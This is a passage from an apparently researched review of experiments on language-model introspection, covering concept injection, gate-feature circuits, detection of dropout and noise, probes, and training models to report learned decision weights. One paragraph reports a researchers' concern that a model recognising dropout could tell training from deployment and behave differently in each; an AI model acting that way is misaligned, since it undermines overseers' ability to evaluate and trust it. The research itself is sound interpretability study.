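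The score would be 0 if Qwen's choices had nothing to do with the injections, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if it always chose correctly. Each bit is equivalent to halving the number of candidates. With the accurate description of the injection, Qwen scored 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory one, which is like narrowing nine candidates to about six and about four, respectively. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, Qwen picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was injected and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

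Random noise couldn't produce such choices, but Lederman and Mahowald object that something other than introspection could. Injecting "death" makes the model more likely to produce anything related to death, including the word's number on a list, whether or not the model has recognised an injected thought. Removing the vector before the question weakens this objection but doesn't fully answer it, because the activations from the opening exchange still carry the concept. A conversation actually about death would probably bias the choice in the same way, and that wouldn't count as introspection.

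The two groups also disagree about whether noticing an injection and naming the injected concept are one ability. Of the 24 prompts, those that made Qwen-32B more likely to report an injection also tended to help it pick the right concept, with a correlation of 0.68. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared capacity, and vgel and colleagues point out that planting the word "Bread." may have helped Lederman and Mahowald's models much as a list of options does. But in the two larger models the correlation was only about 0.2 and not statistically significant, so a single mechanism for noticing and naming may exist only in Qwen-32B, or not at all.

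### Trained denials and closed models

These studies use different models, prompts and scoring rules, so it is hard to know which of their disagreements are real. To address this, Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models in a review published on 4 December 2026 by Eleos AI, a research organisation concerned with the welfare of AI systems. His conclusion is sceptical, partly because he assumes that current training methods shouldn't be expected to produce introspection, and so asks for strong evidence before accepting it. He doesn't think a definite verdict is possible yet.

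He also examines how a model's accuracy relates to its tendency to deny having mental states on the grounds that it is an AI. One source of that tendency is the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) found that using the template in eight small open models made disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" more common and phrases like "I feel" less common. In three of the models, he found a direction in the activations that controls the disclaimers. Removing this direction reduced the disclaimers, and adding it produced them even without the template. A random direction of the same size had little effect.

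A habit of denial can hide detection in these experiments, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suspect, but it can also make detection look better than it is. A model that always denies having thoughts will have no false positives. If an injected vector happens to weaken the habit, the model will say yes only on injected trials, without having detected the injection. Qwen's claim to feel that it had hands fits this explanation well, since an AI assistant would normally deny that too. A low false positive rate is therefore weaker evidence of detection than it seems, unless the experimenter also checks what else the model stops denying.

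Shiller considers closed models such as Claude the most plausible candidates for introspection. Claude's results may be better than Qwen's, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at its best layer and strength. Qwen succeeded 13.9% of the time at its best layer, averaged over strengths but counting only coherent replies. With figures this close, the explanations that work for Qwen could also account for Claude's results. Anthropic could test this by asking Claude whether *another* model has received an injection, and by adding trials in which the prompt promotes the concept and nothing is injected.

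## How a model detects an injected concept, and which training produces the ability

A model might report an injection because it has a mechanism that detects it, or because the injection pushes it towards "yes" or lowers its confidence. We can't tell which from its answers alone. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, whom Lindsey advised, traced what happens between the injection and the answer, mainly in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers.

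They injected 500 concepts at layer 37, with 100 trials for each, and Gemma reported an injection 38% of the time. It reported 55 of the concepts in at least 90% of trials and 63 in none. Gemma did best on concrete things such as garlic and thunderstorms and never reported irony or karma, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 had done best on abstract nouns. The prompts in these experiments numbered the trials from 1 to 10, and Gemma made no false reports with those numbers. Some other numbers did cause false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report a thought about apples.

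Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, got similar results with 150 concrete nouns. With a blank grey image in the prompt, Gemma reported 44.7% of injections and made three false reports in 972 trials without an injection. It never reported random vectors of the same size, and injection never turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 factual questions. But detection fell to 15.3% when the image showed an unrelated object.

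### From an injected vector to a "yes"

Each layer of the model has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one part at a time with its average output in runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45 reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only part that clearly raised detection when they copied its output from a run with an injection into one without. So it is partly necessary and partly sufficient for detection.

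The researchers used transcoders to see what the MLPs compute. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation of an MLP that splits its computation into many features, each of which responds to some pattern in the activations. The researchers found a circuit with two stages.

In the layers just after the injection, the vector activates features called evidence carriers. Some respond to particular topics, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to interjections and informal changes of subject. The carriers suppress a much smaller set of gate features in layers 45 to 61. Without an injection, the gates are active and promote the default answer, "No". The most influential gate also responds to ordinary text that leads up to an emphatic no, as in "oh no" or "can't say no". When the carriers suppress the gates, the gates promote "No" less strongly and Gemma can answer yes.

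A single stage couldn't do this, because the gates turn down whether the researchers inject a vector or its opposite. One feature measures activations along one direction, so it rises for one of the two and not for the other. A pair of carriers facing opposite ways solves the problem. In a simplified version, where x is the size of the disturbance along some direction and b is the gate's normal level:

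c₁ = max(0, x), c₂ = max(0, −x)

gate = max(0, b − c₁ − c₂) = max(0, b − |x|)

If b is 5, the gate's value is 5 without an injection and 1 when x is 4 or −4. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of carriers, which together seem to cover many directions.

The researchers first injected concepts while holding up to 200 gates at their normal level, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Then, without injecting a concept, they set the gates to the values they take after an injection, and Gemma reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Doing the same to the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no difference in either test. Detection therefore seems to work by removing a "No" rather than adding a "Yes".

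The evidence for the carriers is weaker. Removing them roughly doubled the main gate's activation after an injection, so they suppress it. Holding about 441,000 carriers at their normal level cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. But copying all their values from injected runs into ordinary runs raised detection to only about 10.5%. If the two-stage account were complete, this should have suppressed the gates and raised detection about as much as setting them directly. Some of the signal must take another route, or the transcoders miss part of it. The main gate's activation also had a correlation of only −0.23 with detection across concepts, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation.

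### Noticing and naming

To study naming separately from detection, the researchers prefilled Gemma's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, as Anthropic later did with Sonnet 4.5. Gemma then named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Holding the gates at their normal level blocked most detection but reduced correct naming only to 46.2%.

Detection and naming also depend on different layers. Detection was highest for injections in the middle of the model, while naming kept improving as the injection moved towards the end. A bread vector added near the output makes the word "bread" more likely with little further processing, but later layers have to detect an alteration before the model can report it. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that models detect an injection without identifying its content. The separation is only partial, since holding the carriers at their normal level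 cut correct naming to 38.3%. Carriers hold some information about the concept, but much of it seems to be lost at the gates.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, object that a transcoder is an approximation, so its features may not match what the model computes. They instead studied attention heads in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each model saw ten labelled tokens and had to give the label of the one that had received an injection, or answer "none". The three models located 44% to 66% of injections on average, compared with 10% for guessing a position. These figures cover only concepts that had worked especially well in earlier trials.

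In each model, a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads and router heads. They combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models chose the position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3–5%. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs made the models answer "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the position. Macar and colleagues had found no single critical attention head in Gemma-3-27B, but heads can matter as a group even if no single one is critical.

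### Do some vectors simply point towards "yes"?

Gemma may detect some concepts more often because their vectors happen to lie along a direction that promotes "yes" answers in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) agrees with Hahami and colleagues that a general push toward "yes" explains the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

To test this in Gemma, Macar and colleagues divided their concepts into 242 that Gemma reported in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it reported less often. Subtracting one group's average vector from the other's gave a direction d. They then split each concept vector v into two parts:

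v = (v · d) d + r

The first part is the portion of v along d, and r is the rest. Exchanging the first part between easy and hard concepts lowered detection of the easy ones from 66.1% to 39.0% and raised detection of the hard ones from 8.8% to 34.2%. Exchanging r instead had nearly as large an effect, moving the rates to 44.4% and 32.8%. So d explains only part of the difference between the groups. If it explained all of it, exchanging the first part would have swapped the two detection rates completely, and exchanging r would have changed nothing.

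That rules out d as a complete explanation, but some other direction might still be one. A second experiment tests all single-direction explanations at once. Suppose Gemma detects an injected vector v exactly when w · v is greater than a threshold t, for some direction w. The threshold can't be negative, because Gemma detects nothing when v is zero. So if Gemma detects v, then w · (−v) is negative, and Gemma can't detect −v. The researchers injected both A − B and B − A for pairs of concepts A and B. Gemma detected both in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easy concepts, which is impossible under the rule, and in 3.2% of pairs of hard concepts. Lindsey had seen something similar in Claude, which detected the negatives of concept vectors about as well as the originals.

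A loss of confidence could still pass this test, because it might weaken a default "No" whichever way the vector points. The gates do something like this. But a loss of confidence couldn't explain why Gemma reported some concepts at least 90% of the time.

Part of the sceptical explanation may still be right. Adding d to Gemma's activations during ordinary prompts made its replies more assertive and less cautious. A concept vector with a large component along d might therefore produce more yes answers partly by making Gemma more assertive.

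### What preference training adds

Pretraining doesn't give Gemma the ability. Its pretrained version answered yes in 42.3% of ordinary trials and about 40% of injected ones. Macar and colleagues then studied OLMo-3.1-32B to find out when the ability appears, since its developers have published versions from each stage of training.

After pretraining, OLMo went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO does this by reducing a loss:

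loss = −ln σ(β[ln(p/p₀) − ln(q/q₀)])

Here p and q are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, p₀ and q₀ are the same probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, and β is a scaling factor. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training, p/p₀ and q/q₀ are both 1, and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, if the preferred answer becomes 20 times as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely, the loss falls to 0.44.

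Neither the pretrained nor the supervised version of OLMo could distinguish injected trials from ordinary ones. The model could first do so after DPO, with a false positive rate near zero. To find out which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers trained the supervised version further in different ways, using 5,000 pairs of answers.

| Further training of the supervised version | Detection rate minus false positive rate, in points |
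|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | −15.6 |

The model had to learn from the contrast between good and bad answers, with the good ones marked as preferred. Training on good answers alone wasn't enough. The subject mattered less. No single subject was necessary, and training only on pairs about mathematics gave a gap of 7.8 points.

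These effects are small and depend on the settings. DPO gave OLMo no ability to discriminate when β was 0.5. DPO on the pretrained Gemma produced a gap of 4.6 points at best, compared with 38.2 in the released model, so Gemma's full training must contribute more. Macar and colleagues don't know how contrastive training produces the ability.

Post-training may mainly teach a model to answer "No" reliably by default. The main gate's response to injection is much weaker in the pretrained Gemma, and a model that says yes 40% of the time regardless of injection has no stable default for an injection to change. In a comment on the online summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a reader suggests that preference training connects representations the model already has to its answers. That would fit with evidence that pretrained models can already locate injections. Post-training can also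 reduce reporting, since trained refusal behaviour suppresses both true and false reports.

### A trained vector that brings out more reports

If Gemma's activations contain more evidence of injections than its answers reveal, a small change to the model might make it report more of them. The researchers trained only a bias vector of 5,376 numbers, which they added to the output of one MLP on every trial. The training examples covered 400 concepts, and the target reply reported the injection and named the concept if there was one, and denied an injection otherwise. On 100 other concepts, the detection rate rose by 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by 55, still with no false positives.

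The bias vector is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about whether a concept was injected. That information must come from the activations. Gemma's ordinary detection rate is therefore a lower bound on how often an injection leaves a trace the model could report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by changing only the prompt.

This result doesn't show that the ordinary rate is a lower bound on introspection. The training used 8,000 examples with the right answers, and a linear probe trained on such examples could also find information that the model never uses. The result does show that Gemma needs very little change to start using such information in its own answers.

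The bias vector didn't improve Gemma's self-knowledge in general. In one test, the researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions and checked whether Gemma mentioned a hint in its reasoning when the hint had changed its answer. On general-knowledge questions, it did so in 37.5% of cases without the vector and 21.5% with it. Gemma's success rate at recognising replies that someone else had written for it also fell, from 36.3% to 16.1%. Its replies in these tests were about half as long with the vector, probably because the training examples were short and confident.

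### How close this comes to self-monitoring

Singh and colleagues want evidence of a second-order process that can be separated from the processing it represents, and they cite this circuit as one of the "first steps" towards it. The circuit has separable parts. Many different injections act on the same gates, and holding those gates at their normal level blocks most reports of an injection but leaves most of the ability to name concepts intact. Zou and colleagues found a similar division between noticing an anomaly and locating it, and they argue that noticing one can be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it.

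But a separable process needn't represent anything about the model's own state. The simplified gate above is a threshold rule, much like the norm rule that Singh and colleagues imagined. Gemma's circuit is more selective, since the length of a concept vector barely predicts whether Gemma will detect it, and random vectors have no effect. Still, a rule can respond to only some directions without representing that someone has altered the activations.

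Gemma's mistakes suggest that it has no such representation. It was one of the models that confused injections with prompts designed to push a concept. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that, with a reworded prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures even though they had injected nothing. It named thoughts associated with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. The lay summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls the ability "limited but mechanistically grounded", which seems fair. The circuit shows that Gemma's reports depend on its internal states through a distinct process, but not that the process is about those states.

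Researchers could inject concepts while asking Gemma unrelated yes-or-no questions, and measure how much the gates turn down. If the gates turned down as much as they do when Gemma is asked about its own state, they would probably be part of a general tendency to answer "No" that many disturbances can weaken. If they turned down only when the question concerned Gemma's own state, the case for self-monitoring would be stronger.

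## Detecting noise and other changes that carry no meaning

Injecting a concept vector makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, whether or not the model detects the injection. Random noise doesn't favour any topic, so if a model reports noise in its activations, the noise can't simply have steered it towards that topic. The noise might still make the model more likely to answer "yes", so some researchers ask the model where a change took place instead of whether there was one.

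### Asking where the change is

Hahami and colleagues had found that a push towards answering yes explained Llama 3.1 8B's reports of injections. They also asked the model a harder question, which was where the injection was. They listed ten short sentences, injected a concept over one of them, and started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". They took the most probable number as its answer. They tested each list ten times, with the injection in a different sentence each time, so a model that always answered "3" would score 10%.

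Llama scored up to 88% for injections at layer 2 and 65% at layer 4, but only about 10% from layer 11 onwards. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the layer after the injection increased their attention most to the altered sentence. The right answer then emerged gradually over the next dozen or more layers. Hahami and colleagues suggest that late injections fail because too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer.

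Asking for a location doesn't rule out every bias, however, because an altered sentence might attract the model's answer whatever the question is.

### Dropout and Gaussian noise

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using changes that carry no meaning. Dropout sets each number in an activation vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining numbers by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average the same. With p = 0.5, for example, (2, −1, 4, 3) might become (4, 0, 8, 0). Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each number, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

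The researchers showed a model the same sentence twice, labelled A and B, and applied dropout or noise to one copy at every layer. They then asked the model which sentence had been perturbed. All eight models (8 to 36 billion parameters) reached at least about 80% accuracy once the change was strong enough, and most reached 100%. Guessing would give 50%. The models didn't need to be warned in advance, and most could reach 90% even when the sentence was only three tokens long.

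To check whether models would choose the altered sentence regardless of the question, the researchers used pairs of sentences on different topics, altered one, and asked a question such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always chose the altered sentence would be right half the time. Every model had a range of alteration strengths at which it could locate the change and still answer at least 95% of these questions correctly. For Qwen3-32B, the range was 18% to 54% dropout. Most models also didn't assign lower probability to the words in the altered copy, so they weren't just choosing the more surprising text.

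Someone who read only the prompt couldn't have given the right answer, so the task meets the condition of privileged access. But it may not require a model to represent its own processing. A person can tell which of two recordings is muffled by listening to them, without thinking about her hearing.

Fornasiere and colleagues also showed the models one sentence and asked whether anything had perturbed it. Without any change, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest usable strengths, most answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise. As controls, the researchers applied the same changes while asking about obvious facts and about things the model had no information about, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. The coin question is the better control, because even a small bias towards yes can change an uncertain answer. The researchers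 conclude that a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the results.

The hardest task was to say whether the change was dropout or noise. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both as the strength of the change increased. Qwen3-32B strongly preferred the answer "dropout", and its accuracy on noise rose only from 4.4% to 14.5%. When the labels were "masking" and "jitter" instead, it had almost no initial preference and identified noise correctly up to 86.7% of the time. Fifty control pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", did not produce the same pattern, so the meaning of the words seems to matter. Nobody knows how these models connect the words to the changes, since their technical reports don't mention training with either.

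Some developers use dropout in training and turn it off afterwards. Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model able to recognise dropout could distinguish training from deployment and behave differently in each.

Olmo3.1-32B's published checkpoints show that its accuracy at locating these changes stayed near chance for most of pretraining and rose towards the end, well after it could answer simple questions about the sentences. The pretrained model couldn't say whether a single sentence had been altered. After supervised fine-tuning, it said yes more often as the change got stronger, but it could report concept injections only after preference training. Preference training also made it more reluctant to say yes, and the effect was larger on questions with no correct answer, such as the one about the coin. This suggests that the model became more cautious in general, rather than learning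 to deny things about itself.

### A null result from eight models

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Ferrara altered activations in eight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters, while they processed questions from standard benchmarks. He then asked the models whether their computation had changed. Across more than 78,000 measurements, including controls and follow-up questions, he found no useful ability to report the changes. In the largest set of trials, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and a statistical test put any advantage over chance below 0.0015.

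That precision comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison of all eight models had 508 usable pairs, ten of them from the smallest model, because many replies didn't contain a readable answer. The evidence about the other six models is therefore much weaker than the total number of measurements suggests.

Ferrara designed three controls. In sham runs, which he carried out throughout the study, a model answered the same questions with nothing altered.

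Impact-matched perturbations test whether a model detects the particular change or just any disturbance. Most earlier studies used random vectors of the same length as the injected vector, but these may disturb the model less than the injected vector does. Ferrara instead adjusted the random vector to change the model's next-token probabilities as much as the intervention did. The match was close for Qwen2.5-7B, with average changes of 0.231 and 0.234 on his measure. For Mistral, the random vector had about 40% more effect than the intervention. The other six models received random vectors matched only for length.

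The third control was an observer that saw only the text. It should have been whichever performed best among an unaltered copy of the model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on the outputs, but the main results use only the copy. In the main test, the model was also questioned before it had written anything, so the copy saw only the benchmark question. These gaps matter less than they would for a positive result, because the models did not beat even the sham runs.

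GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of readable replies when Ferrara used a random vector, compared with 6.7% for the intended intervention and 4.5% for sham runs. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B also reported random vectors more often than the intended intervention. Ferrara reasonably interprets this as a response to disturbance in general, but that complicates the null finding, because some of these models may have detected noise, as Fornasiere and colleagues' models did. The random vectors could also have made the models more likely to answer yes to any question, which can't be ruled out without unrelated control questions.

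Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham run. Confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.647, while the yes-or-no answer had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The 0.647 was the largest of eight such estimates, so it is probably somewhat inflated. The intervention may also have lowered Qwen's stated confidence on all questions. Asking how confident it was about an unrelated fact would help test that.

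### What a probe can read

Ferrara trained linear probes on activations from the layer he had altered, and the probes detected the intervention with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral. Probes on later layers made no mistakes on 48 test examples, so the information was still available shortly before the models answered. He concludes that the information is present in the internal state but does not reach the verbal report.

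He fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report interventions, and it got all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials right, even though the altered trials used random directions it hadn't seen in training. His scoring can therefore register success, but this doesn't show that the original model could have reported the changes in the main experiments. The fine-tuned model had learned to report when a random direction replaced the activations at the first three tokens, whereas the main experiments made different changes, such as zeroing or rescaling activations.

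*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with emotional states. Its experiments injected directions for pain, sadness or fear, a random direction, or nothing. Just before the models gave their reports, a probe distinguished these five conditions with 93.9% to 99.7% accuracy. The same procedure reached only 33.5% to 56% on the text alone. Yet the models did not report being in pain, although Llama sometimes reported a change without calling it pain.

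A signal that a probe can read from a model isn't necessarily self-knowledge. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) studies words that models fail to produce. Probes predicted these failures better than the models' own statements did, but the average failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted them better than any probe. The probes may have been detecting how hard the question was, which depends on the question as much as on the model.

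### A trace that exists before training

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared probes with models' answers during pretraining. They used Hahami and colleagues' task with nine sentences, so chance was 11.1%, and injected a mixture of concept vectors and random directions. After OLMo 3 32B had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, a small fraction of the total, a probe located the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

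The probe reached 37.2% before any training. Rubin and colleagues then built three networks with random weights and gave them numbered sentences with no instructions or question. After a strong injection, a probe could locate the altered sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones even when the weights are random, so altering the fourth sentence leaves a different trace from altering the seventh. The trace disappeared when the researchers blocked attention to the altered sentence.

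This limits what success at localisation can prove. The architecture supplies a rough trace of the location, pretraining makes that trace very easy to read, and the model only has to learn to connect it with a sentence number. To explain why it gave an answer, or whether a hint influenced it, the model needs information that may be much harder to extract. Adding a trained bias vector to Gemma, for example, greatly improved the model's reports of injections but made it less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers.

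Rubin and colleagues also used very large injections, with an added vector four times as long as a typical activation in their main setting. If the two vectors are at right angles, the original activation accounts for only about 6% of the squared length of their sum. Asking comprehension questions, as Fornasiere and colleagues did, would show whether the model could still read the sentence.

Comparing a probe with a model also isn't entirely fair, because Rubin and colleagues trained each probe on 288 labelled trials and gave the model no examples. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe's training rather than from a missing connection between the model's state and its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues found that labelled examples in the prompt also made most of their eight models better at telling dropout from noise, and three passed 75% accuracy on average.

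### Why some models succeed and others fail

| Experiment | Parameters | What changed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | 8 billion | A concept vector over one sentence, early layers | Which of ten sentences? | Up to 88%; chance 10% |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | 8–36 billion | Dropout or noise in one sentence, every layer | Which of two sentences? | About 80–100%; chance 50% |
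| Rubin and colleagues | 32 billion | A concept or random vector over one sentence, layer 0 | Which of nine sentences? | 89.6%; chance 11.1% |
| Zou and colleagues | 4–12 billion | A random vector at one token, layer 0 or 3 | Which of ten tokens, or none? | 0–6.7%; 10% for guessing a position |
| Ferrara | 0.5–15 billion | Mainly the activations at layer 16 | Did anything change? | AUROC 0.5007; chance 0.5 |

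Model size can't fully explain the different results. Llama 3.1 8B located changes well in experiments by Hahami and colleagues and by Fornasiere and colleagues, but showed no ability to detect them in Ferrara's smaller set of trials. Larger models might still do better on Ferrara's test, but nobody has tried it on models above 15 billion parameters.

The form of the question matters. Fornasiere and colleagues made the same kinds of changes in both of their tasks. Olmo3.1-32B could almost always tell which of two sentences they had altered, but when shown a single altered sentence and asked whether it had been changed, it rarely said yes. Choosing between two sentences lets the model compare them, and a general reluctance to say yes doesn't affect the choice.

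Where the change is made also matters, at least for localisation. Moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 cut OLMo's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%, and Llama 8B failed from layer 11 onwards. Ferrara's main experiments used layer 16, and his wider tests on three models started at layer 8, so he did not test the layers where localisation works best. His models might have reported changes at earlier layers, but that is conjecture. Hahami and colleagues' yes-or-no experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because a push towards answering yes explained Llama's answers even at layer 0.

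Within a single experiment, stronger changes are usually easier for a model to report, until they become strong enough to disrupt it. Comparing strengths across experiments is much harder. Rubin and colleagues estimate that Hahami and colleagues' best injection was about twice the length of a typical activation, which is half the strength Rubin and colleagues used. But vectors of the same relative length can disturb two models by different amounts. Ferrara varied the strength in only two models.

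Zou and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Their models could locate many concept vectors, but reported a change no more often when given random vectors of the same length than when nothing had been changed. They take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector. But in Rubin and colleagues' experiment at layer 6, OLMo located random directions with 32.6% accuracy, compared with 42.8% for concepts. Zou and colleagues altered one token instead of a whole sentence, allowed the answer "none", and chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested each one separately with random vectors. The easiest first test would be to remove "none" from the allowed answers.

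## Training models to report how they decide

Developers more often want a model to explain why it made a decision than to report that someone has tampered with its activations. But they can only check its explanation if they know the real reasons, and usually nobody does. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the reasons at random and training a model to act on them.

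### Choosing a flat for Macbeth

They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. A positive weight means that the character wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight that he wants less. They rescaled every attribute x to run from 0 to 1, and the character always picked the option with the higher score:

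score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Attribute | Hidden weight | Flat A | Flat B | A's lead over B | Learned weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +40 | 70 | 40 |
| Ceiling height | −60 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −30 | −50 | 30 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −10 | 30 | 60 |
| Quiet | −40 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +20 | −30 | −60 |
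| Walkability | 90 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −45 | 80 | 40 |

Flat A gains 60 points on floor area and quiet but loses 85 on the other attributes, so Macbeth chooses flat B.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples contained the options and the choice, but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character. To estimate the weights the models had learned, the researchers used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted these choices. The estimated weights correlated with the hidden ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

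In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.54 with its learned weights, and GPT-4o-mini's had a correlation of 0.50. The reported weights in the table also have a correlation of 0.54 with the learned ones, so they illustrate how rough such reports are. Four of them have the right sign, but the weight for ceiling height wrongly implies that Macbeth likes high ceilings, which he avoids.

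The models couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, which were in other conversations. Common sense wouldn't have helped much either, because the weights were random. When the researchers asked the original models the same questions, their answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models had learned.

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to report the correct weights for 50 of the characters, tested them on the other 50, and repeated this with the two halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation anyone has measured in people is about 0.80.

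This training also improved reports about decisions where the models had no planted preferences, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Across 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. So the training did more than help the models retrieve planted weights. But these weights weren't random, so common sense could again help a model guess them. A model might use the same assumptions about Jean Valjean to choose his cereal and to guess his weights, and the training might have taught it to express such guesses on the researchers' scale. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether another model could have guessed the weights equally well.

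### Stored self-knowledge

The method comes from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to have broad tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the training examples showed the behaviour without naming it and the prompts gave no hint of it, yet the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy. The models might have had some access to those tendencies, or the training that made them take risks might also have made them describe themselves as risk-seeking, without the description depending on the tendency.

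Plunkett and colleagues take no position on which explanation applies to their own results. Singh and colleagues also note that the reported weights may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. This is more plausible because the model is asked how heavily it weighted each attribute "while making your decision", even though it hasn't written down any decision in that conversation.

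The preferences also belong to Macbeth rather than the model. A model that had inferred from 50 examples that Macbeth likes large flats could report this like any other fact about a character. Anyone with the same examples could infer it too, since logistic regression can recover the preferences from them. The reports would then fail the test proposed by Binder and colleagues, which requires that a stronger model with the first model's training data still can't match its self-knowledge.

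Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain why the difference matters for safety. Stored knowledge such as "I am risk-seeking" may be wrong in an unfamiliar situation, and training can't cover every situation a model will face. A report that depends on the state it describes is more likely to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations.

One way to tell the two apart is to change a model's behaviour and see whether its reports change too. Guo and colleagues trained models to report whether removing a cue would change their answers, and combined this with other training that altered the models' behaviour. The reports followed the new behaviour even though the researchers never updated the labels, so they can't have been copies of the labels. This could happen even when the labels came from a model of a different family, provided that the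 two models behaved similarly. Nobody has shown the same for the weights that GPT-4o reported.

### Explaining features and interventions

Knowing how much Macbeth cares about ceilings says little about how a model represents ceilings or uses them to decide. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked models about their internal workings more directly. They trained small open models to answer three kinds of question:

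- **Features.** What sort of text activates a particular direction in the residual stream? If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- **Activation patching.** A model is completing "Paris is the capital of". If activations from "Rome is the capital of" replace some of its own, will its answer change, and to what?
- **Input ablation.** A multiple-choice question comes with a hint such as "The answer is B". Would the answer change without the hint?

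For the last two, the researchers found the correct answer by making the change and recording the result. Features are harder to check, because no experiment yields the correct description. The researchers used a public library of descriptions that other language models had written based on text that activated each feature. They also had a "simulator" model predict from a description where the feature would be active, and correlated its predictions with the real activations.

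The library's descriptions are a weak standard for judging the trained model's answers. Li and colleagues examined 100 answers that had scored zero for failing to match the library, and attributed about 44 of those scores to poor library descriptions. For one feature that responds to phrases like "rather than", the library's description mentions technical terms about algorithms, while the trained model's correctly mentions comparisons and contrasts. On the simulator test, the trained model's descriptions scored slightly higher than the library descriptions it had learned from.

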